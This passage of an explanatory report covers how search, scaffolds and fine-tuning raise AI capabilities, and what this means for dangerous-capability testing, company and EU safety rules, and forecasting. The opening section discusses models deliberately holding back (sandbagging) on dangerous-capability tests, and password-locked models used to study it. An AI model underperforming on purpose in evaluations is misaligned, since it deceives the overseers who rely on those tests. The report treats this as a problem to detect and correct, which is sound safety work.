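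The developer trains the model on some dangerous tasks and tests it on others. This works only if a model that would hold back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, because otherwise training has nothing to correct. The training must also reward better performance and change the model's behaviour. Redwood Research considers it plausible that a few examples would stop a model from holding back, since a few examples are enough to stop a model from refusing requests.

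The argument can fail in several ways:

- **Too few tasks.** Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training. If the model holds back on only one task and that task is in the test set, training may not correct it.
- **Poor examples.** A model's best strategy may differ from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training a model to imitate the experts could make it perform worse.
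- **No examples.** Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers can't train a model on attacks that nobody has discovered.
- **Too little exploration.** Reinforcement learning can strengthen a strategy only if the model tries it. A model might avoid the most effective strategies, either deliberately or because it rarely thinks of them.

Fine-tuning doesn't replace search either. Even after training on its own searches, AlphaGo Zero's network was far stronger with search than without it. A fine-tuned model's single answers therefore don't show the upper limit of its ability, and testers should add search to that model too. They should also search with the original weights, because Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts at each.

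Researchers can test whether fine-tuning can recover a hidden ability by training a model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password, then fine-tuning it to try to restore its full performance without the password. They can do this only for abilities they have already observed, so the test can't show how much an uninvented search method would add.

### Safety margins

A developer can also add safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level, which leaves some margin for unknown methods. That margin has to be larger than any improvement that might arrive before the next test.

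Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and the dangerous level, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also called for using 1% of compute for elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

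Anthropic had already struggled to follow the rule. In a public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic methods such as best-of-N, though Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which left the size of the margin to judgement.

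Capability curves can help set a minimum margin. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points, a 5-point margin will be gone by the time compute is ten times cheaper. However, this minimum accounts only for known methods.

Many developers use easier abilities as warning signs because they expect a model to gain them before the dangerous one. Google DeepMind's original safety framework explicitly included a buffer of this kind, as Barnett and Thiergart note. But a better search method could improve both abilities at once. Suppose a developer plans to act when a model solves 50% of a set of easier tasks, and considers it dangerous once it solves 50% of a harder set. The model now solves 20% of the easier tasks and 2% of the harder ones. If a new scaffold raises these figures to 70% and 55%, the model passes both thresholds together and the developer gets no advance warning.

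### Retesting and monitoring after release

Redwood Research suggests testing the model with the best methods available, then repeating the test as methods improve. If the model becomes dangerous, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it.

If a developer retests a model every six months and new search methods appear at random times, people can use a new method for an average of three months before the next test. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards, code repositories and social media, and reassessing models when a new technique appears. Developers could reduce the work of retesting by first rerunning the tasks that a model had failed, since they already know it can do the others.

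Testers won't find attackers' secret methods in public sources. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a spying campaign. Goemans and colleagues cite this as an example of attackers building their own systems on top of a commercial model.

A company that hosts a model can look for signs of such systems in how customers use it. For example, a sudden increase in a customer's compute use might indicate a large search for software flaws. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse will always stand out, because ordinary customers may also use a lot of compute. They suggest combining usage data with automated checks for dangerous content and information about who the customer is. This would raise legal and privacy problems and might detect an attack only after it had begun.

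Developers can also take precautions before they have a final result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had already applied its strictest security rules to work with Astra. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had led the company to conclude that the model had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion before applying the rules, Astra would have had weaker protection in the meantime.

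### Weights that can't be recalled

None of these responses works fully once a developer has released a model's weights or someone has stolen them. The developer can retest the model and discover that a new search method has made it dangerous, but can't withdraw the copies that other people already have.

The safety margin for an open model has to cover every method that people might invent while the model is still useful to an attacker. Suppose that better methods double a model's effective strength each year. A hosted model that the developer retests every six months would then need about a 1.4-fold margin, while an open model that people will use for five years would need a 32-fold margin.

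A red team also can't easily stand in for everyone who might use the weights. Redwood Research thinks a developer is unlikely to match the entire machine-learning research community. Barnett and Thiergart add that attackers with the weights are in nearly the same position as the testers, because they can fine-tune the model themselves.

The best time to test an open model with very large compute budgets, fine-tuning and several kinds of search is before its release, because the developer can't keep it from spreading afterwards. With a hosted model, the developer can still add safeguards later.

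### What current rules require

Company policies differ in how much detail they give about elicitation. The table compares the relevant wording in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies with that in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rules | Elicitation and test-time compute | Retesting or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk; no rule on test-time compute | A report on risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models |
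| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "Highest-capability tier of system settings" and "best presently-available scaffolds" | Watches for new techniques and will "reassess our evaluations as needed" |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | "Appropriate" access, information and time for outside testers | Monitoring after a model goes on the market |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to addressing unknown search methods. It describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in use, and says OpenAI takes this uncertainty into account. It also calls for testing to include fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. But the highest system setting determines only how hard a model works in one run, not how many runs an attacker might make. The framework sets no minimum number of tokens or attempts, and it calls for retesting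 "as needed" without setting a deadline. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

Anthropic's policy has become less specific. The 2024 version required testers to match the efforts they expected from attackers. The current version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed first on its website in December, calls for an argument about the level of risk instead of a set testing procedure. Anthropic explained in 2024 that detailed methods can become outdated when researchers develop new ones. That is a good reason not to require a particular kind of search, but a policy could require results at several budgets without naming the method.

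The triggers for Anthropic's extra analyses concern new models. So if an outsider published a much better scaffold for an existing model, the policy wouldn't clearly require Anthropic to investigate before its next regular report, though it could do so immediately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

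*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU Code doesn't specify whether "appropriate" access means best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The paper proposes three levels of access for testers, ranging from only sending the model prompts and reading its answers to fine-tuning it and examining its internal workings.

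Testers need time as well as access. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. AlphaProof needed days of extra training for each Olympiad problem it solved in 2024. A tester with a few days could hardly try one method that slow, let alone develop a new one.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Goemans and colleagues class both laws among rules that focus on developers' decisions to build and release models. But a search method that an outsider invents a year after a model's release can change how dangerous the model is, without the developer deciding to build or release anything new.

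### Why training-compute thresholds miss later gains

Some rules require extra scrutiny for models based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act places models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a higher-risk group. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10<sup>26</sup>.

These thresholds are easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much compute it used to train a model. But that total doesn't change when someone gives the finished model more time, more attempts or a better scaffold, so the model's performance can rise while it stays below the threshold.

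Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. This shows that training compute can be a poor guide to ability. It does not show that test-time compute was solely responsible for R1's performance, because reinforcement learning had also changed the model's weights.

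Counting the compute of each task wouldn't solve the problem. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations to process a billion tokens. That is only 1/50,000 of the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, yet a budget of that size can determine whether a model completes a week-long task. Caparelli Piochi also says that agents can use far more compute in total than was used to train the model. This may be true across many users, but this model would need to process about 50 trillion tokens on a single task to reach the threshold.

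A training threshold can still help regulators choose which models to test first. A lower threshold would cover more models, but regulators would still need to test what those models could do with more search.

### Capability gains made outside the model

Goemans and colleagues argue that this problem affects more than training thresholds. Most safety rules assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the compute and data used to train it, and that developers can therefore test it before release and choose suitable safeguards. Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. These gains may come from more test-time compute, better scaffolds and specialised fine-tuning, or access to restricted assets such as classified data.

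These gains cost far less than training a leading model, and a successful scaffold can spread freely once someone publishes it. Developers can't predict everything that millions of users will try. Pre-release tests therefore become less reliable as more progress comes from these sources.

The paper gives several examples of weaker models catching up. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini by using a method that repeatedly combines a model's own answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The DeepSeek comparison involves two different models, so it doesn't show how much the extra tokens contributed.

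Goemans and colleagues still support testing models before release, but they recommend estimating what an attacker with particular resources could achieve in a given time, because the absolute limit of a model's ability is becoming too hard to find. They also propose rules for companies that build powerful systems on other developers' models, and measures that make society harder to harm. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop an attacker whatever model or search method they used.

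One objection is that such measures may be impractical or premature. Regulators would struggle to identify the few dangerous systems among thousands of ordinary ones, and extra rules could become a formality. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of their proposals may fail, but think it would be riskier to wait until pre-release tests had clearly stopped working.

A more basic objection is that the base model still limits what search and scaffolding can achieve. Many of the best-known successes, such as Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that found a previously unknown software flaw, used leading or nearly leading models. If the objection is right, developers of the strongest models remain the most important people to regulate. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people will be able to cause serious harm as widely available systems improve, even if the most capable systems still depend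 on the best models.

The history of search supports both sides. AutoGPT's loop worked poorly with GPT-4, but later agents used the same basic loop with stronger models and did much better. But a new scaffold also made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting flaws without any change to its weights. The reply is strongest for harms that many people might attempt, such as ordinary cybercrime, because a cheaper method could greatly increase the number of capable attackers. It is weaker for abilities that only the best models can reach, where a developer's tests before release are still the best chance of finding the danger first.

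## How should a forecaster allow for gains from search?

To include search in a forecast, we need to express its gains in the same unit as other progress. Researchers have mostly used training compute, estimating how much larger a training run would have to be to produce the same improvement. A forecaster can then convert that estimate into months of progress.

### Exchange rates between training and search

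The cleanest early measurement comes from the board game Hex. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. With a search of 64 positions per move and perfect play set at zero, strength between the beginner's level and perfect play followed

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(training operations) − 430 · (board width) − 4,400

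A tenfold increase in training therefore added about 500 Elo. Jones then varied the search on the 9 × 9 board from 1 position to 512. At equal strength, each tenfold increase in training replaced about a 15-fold increase in search, so

test-time compute ∝ (training compute)<sup>−1.18</sup>

This law compares multiples of training compute with multiples of search compute, which are very different quantities. A network that can play perfectly on the largest board needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position, so searching 480 positions per move instead of 32 adds about 220 million operations. Cutting training from 10<sup>16</sup> operations to 10<sup>15</sup> would save enough operations for that larger search over some 40 million moves. Adding search therefore takes less compute than adding training if a program will play a few strong games, but more if it will play millions.

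Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023) looked for a more general rule by comparing five techniques, including tree search and repeated sampling. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce training compute by about a factor of ten in exchange for a 10- to 100-fold increase in test-time compute. For tasks whose results are easy to check reliably, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a millionfold increase in test-time compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute.

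*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much as an enhancement does. Most of the enhancements it reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20.

The measure can produce implausibly large numbers when extra training barely helps. On one question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 after roughly ten times as much training compute. An agent with tree search scored 39 points more than a simpler agent, which converts to a gain of 10<sup>39/15</sup>, or about 400. The conversion is based on only two models, so Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain. The same method gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics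 test. Researchers also tend to publish comparisons that favor their own methods.

These estimates predate reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated the gain from reasoning at a factor of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. In the Claude models it examined, reasoning training and longer thinking each contributed roughly a factor of three. The longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. At that rate, replacing a tenfold increase in training would take 100 to 400 times as many tokens, a far larger increase than search needed in Hex.

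A more recent estimate is closer to Jones's. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared the best models at different levels of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. The paper describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The difference in computation is probably smaller still, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use less computation per token.

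| Estimate | Increase at test time | Increase in training it replaces | Test-time increase per tenfold increase in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15× | 10× | 15× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, rule of thumb | 10× to 100× | 10× | 10× to 100× |
| Davidson and colleagues, 100 answers and a verifier | 200× | More than 26× | Less than 43× |
| Davidson and colleagues, more samples of computer code | 1,000× | More than 100× | Less than 32× |
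| Epoch AI, longer thinking | 10× to 20× tokens | About 3× | 100× to 400× tokens |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 14× tokens | 10× | 14× tokens |

The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using tools to help customers. Scores levelled off in every period the study covered, so no amount of search replaced training entirely.

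*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) replaces the single exchange rate with a law that predicts the chance of at least one success from both training choices and the number of attempts. It finds that developers who expect to sample many answers should train much smaller models on much more text than the usual rules recommend. A rate measured on models designed to answer once may therefore understate how much search can improve a model designed for it.

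### From tokens to months

AISI's cyber tests allow a direct conversion into time. Raising the token budget 20-fold took the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, so at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the gain in months is

log₂(14/2) × 4.7 = 2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13

The same two points imply that the horizon grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.65, since log 7 / log 20 = 0.65. Doubling the budget would then lengthen the horizon by 57%, equivalent to about three months of progress. Increasing the budget tenfold would be equivalent to about ten months.

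The conversion makes several assumptions:

- **The trend.** AISI measured the 4.7-month doubling time with the small budget. The steeper trend with the large budget implies a doubling every 2.9 months and a gain worth only eight months. Thirteen months is how long the small-budget trend would take to reach 14 hours. Eight months is roughly how long ago the best models with the large budget were at 2 hours.
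- **The horizons.** Both are rounded estimates. If the true values were 2.5 and 12 hours, the gain would be about 11 months at the slower rate, and if they were 1.5 and 16 hours, it would be 16.
- **The shape of the curve.** Two points can't show whether the power law holds between them or beyond 50 million tokens.
- **The domain.** The result may not carry over to work without quick, clear feedback, such as policy advice.

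As a check, another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours with the same increase in tokens, which converts to 12 months and a power of 0.60.

The measured horizon grows as the token budget to the power 0.65, which is lower than we'd expect if tokens were the only limit. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task grow as human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0, so the horizon of a model limited only by its budget should grow as the budget to a power between 1.0 and 1.4. The lower measured power suggests that models also fail long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

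A compute-equivalent gain can also be expressed as a lead in time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold gain is equivalent to a lead of log 10 / log 5 = 1.4 years, or 17 months. Training methods improve as well, which shortens the lead. If they made each unit of compute three times as effective every year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year and the lead would be about ten months.

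### How long does the advantage last?

Search might provide a one-time gain, a lasting second source of growth, or a temporary lead over cheaper models. These possibilities imply different forecasts, even if search helps by the same amount today in all three cases.

Search may give only a one-time gain, because developers began with very little test-time compute and are using up the easy improvements. Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2023 that majority voting and best-of-N might be gains of this kind, because there may not be much better ways to choose among finished answers. Reinforcement learning also started from a small base. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Toby Ord, 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. The model's AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much test-time compute, but only from 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement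 learning. Ord estimates that a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Developers could afford tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute while it was a tiny part of the training total. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the original training compute increases the total by only about 9%. Once it equals the original training compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which developers must pay for every time someone uses the model.

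Ord also estimates that matching the jump between successive GPT generations would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Citing Jones, Ord assumes that a 100-fold increase in training is worth a 1,000-fold increase at test time. But Jones's own rate is 15-fold at test time for each 10-fold increase in training, so a 100-fold increase is worth only 225-fold, which lowers the million to about 50,000. That is still far too much to be practical, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on a few points from charts with incomplete labels. It also cites a much smaller experiment in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope.

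Ord also makes an argument about price in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), which uses a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. The estimate for o3 was $350 near the limit of its ability, compared with $120 for a software engineer. If these costs kept rising, METR's trend would increasingly show what was possible rather than affordable.

A later analysis of METR's data on individual tasks found no such rise. Ord had divided the maximum budget per task by the time horizon, but a few very long tasks determine the size of that budget. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Across successive models, successful runs near the 50% time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would charge. The time horizon still doubled about every three months when spending was limited to 1/32 of the human cost. The analysis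 relied on estimated prices and mostly on successful runs, but it is better evidence about typical costs than a budget set by the longest tasks.

Search may remain a second source of growth because newer models can use larger budgets. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally rose over time, although the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Tillman expects many methods to keep improving at 1,000 to a million times the compute per task used in training, or to have no absolute ceiling, but there is still little evidence for ceilings that high.

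Even without a ceiling, search speeds up progress only while budgets keep growing. At a fixed budget, AISI's 4.7-month doubling time gives 2.6 doublings a year. If budgets also grew tenfold every year, the 0.65 power law would add 2.2 more, making the doubling time about two and a half months. Once budgets stopped growing, progress would continue from a higher level but at its earlier rate. A forecaster who extended the faster trend would be assuming that budgets keep growing tenfold every year.

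On the temporary-lead view, an expensive search shows what cheaper models will do later, as AlphaGo's search did in Go. Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives a more recent example. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months.

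Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, through distillation, shorter reasoning and better hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 25-fold on another, while Ruiloba Portilla found a median of 73-fold for a broader index. If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, a result that costs *K* times too much today becomes affordable after log *K* / log *r* years.

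| Cost today, compared with an affordable price | Costs fall 5-fold a year | Costs fall 10-fold a year | Costs fall 73-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 100× | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000× | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.6 years |

Benchmarks may exaggerate these declines. Distilled models do particularly well on standard tests but seem less reliable elsewhere. Epoch AI also expects that models below some size will lack strong general abilities, regardless of how developers train them.

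The evidence best supports a temporary lead for any particular result, because costs have fallen quickly on every measure above. At the frontier, each new generation of models has so far been able to use a larger budget, so a new lead can replace the old one. The one-time view fits individual methods such as majority voting better than it fits search as a whole.

### Is there a large store of unused capability?

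In 2025, AI safety researchers debated online whether existing models could already do much more than anyone had got them to do. The argument for thinking so was that companies were racing to build new models instead of studying the ones they had. People had kept finding new uses for GPT-3 long after its release, and in three years they would probably know how to get much more out of the models of 2025. If so, a model might pass a danger threshold before a test showed that it had.

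Sceptics asked for examples of useful tasks that current models failed at but could complete if given better prompts or scaffolds. In their experience, models failed on unfamiliar code and difficult bugs because they reasoned poorly. One sceptic pointed out that METR had worked hard on its scaffolds and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for a better model.

According to the most detailed reply, the store of untapped capability had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had brought out much of what was easy to reach. GPT-5 at its highest setting was already fairly expensive, so spending more could bring only limited gains. Very large budgets, comparable to human wages or higher, might show what ordinary models would do 6 to 12 months later. The exception was messy tasks with no clear way to check the results, where models might still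 be performing well below their potential.

A critic objected that spending money sensibly on GPT-5 didn't show that little was left to gain. AISI's later results support this objection in cybersecurity. Runs that cost about $10 on average in AISI's earlier study produced a gain worth 8 to 13 months, while 14 hours of an engineer's time would cost $1,680 at Ord's rate. But AISI tested newer models and started from a small token limit, so part of the gain came from removing a restriction that an ordinary user might not have had.

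One participant proposed a better test, checking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could use the best available methods to match current ones. A researcher could give an old and a new model the same tasks, tools and budget, then improve only the old model's search. If the old model caught up, the time between the two releases would measure how much capability had gone unused.

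### Adding search to a forecast

A forecaster can turn this evidence into an explicit allowance in five steps.

1. **State the budget behind the trend.** Note how many tokens and attempts the tests allowed, and whether the budget grew over time. A trend based on 50-million-token runs already includes the 13-month gain, so adding it again would count it twice.
2. **List known components that nobody has publicly combined.** For the chosen domain, write down the best evaluator, search method, verifier and training method, then look for results that use them together. AlphaProof's training on variants of a problem, for instance, might also help a coding agent that has reliable tests.
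3. **Check the conditions for a large gain.** These are candidates that lead to different results, a reliable check, quick feedback and reversible steps.
4. **Estimate the size of the gain.** A small trial with several budgets is the best evidence. Without one, the conversions above suggest about a year for a strong improvement. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that companies often find improvements worth about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and "every once in a while" 10 times. At fivefold growth a year, these are worth about 1, 5 and 17 months.
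5. **Widen the upper tail.** Assign a probability to each possible gain and combine the resulting forecasts.

For a domain that meets all the conditions, a reasonable starting point is a 20% chance of a new gain worth 12 months and a 5% chance of one worth 36. If *F*(*t*) is the original chance of reaching some level within *t* months, the new chance is

0.75 · *F*(*t*) + 0.20 · *F*(*t* + 12) + 0.05 · *F*(*t* + 36)

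Suppose the original forecast gives a 10% chance within one year, 50% within two, 75% within three, 90% within four and 95% within five.

| Time from now | No new gain | Gain worth 12 months | Gain worth 36 months | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 50% | 90% | 22% |
| 2 years | 50% | 75% | 95% | 57% |

The chance of reaching the level within a year more than doubles, while the chance within two years rises by only seven percentage points. The formula counts the gain in full by each date, so a forecaster who expects it to arrive too late for that should use smaller shifts.

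The probabilities of 20% and 5% are judgements, since nobody has counted how often attempts to add search fail. The 36-month gain is near the top of the range for two well-known successes, Stockfish's neural network and the first reasoning models. For a domain without a reliable check, 5% and 1% would be more reasonable, and the chance within a year would rise only from 10% to 13%. If the original trend already includes jumps from search, the forecaster should also lower these probabilities to avoid counting those jumps twice.
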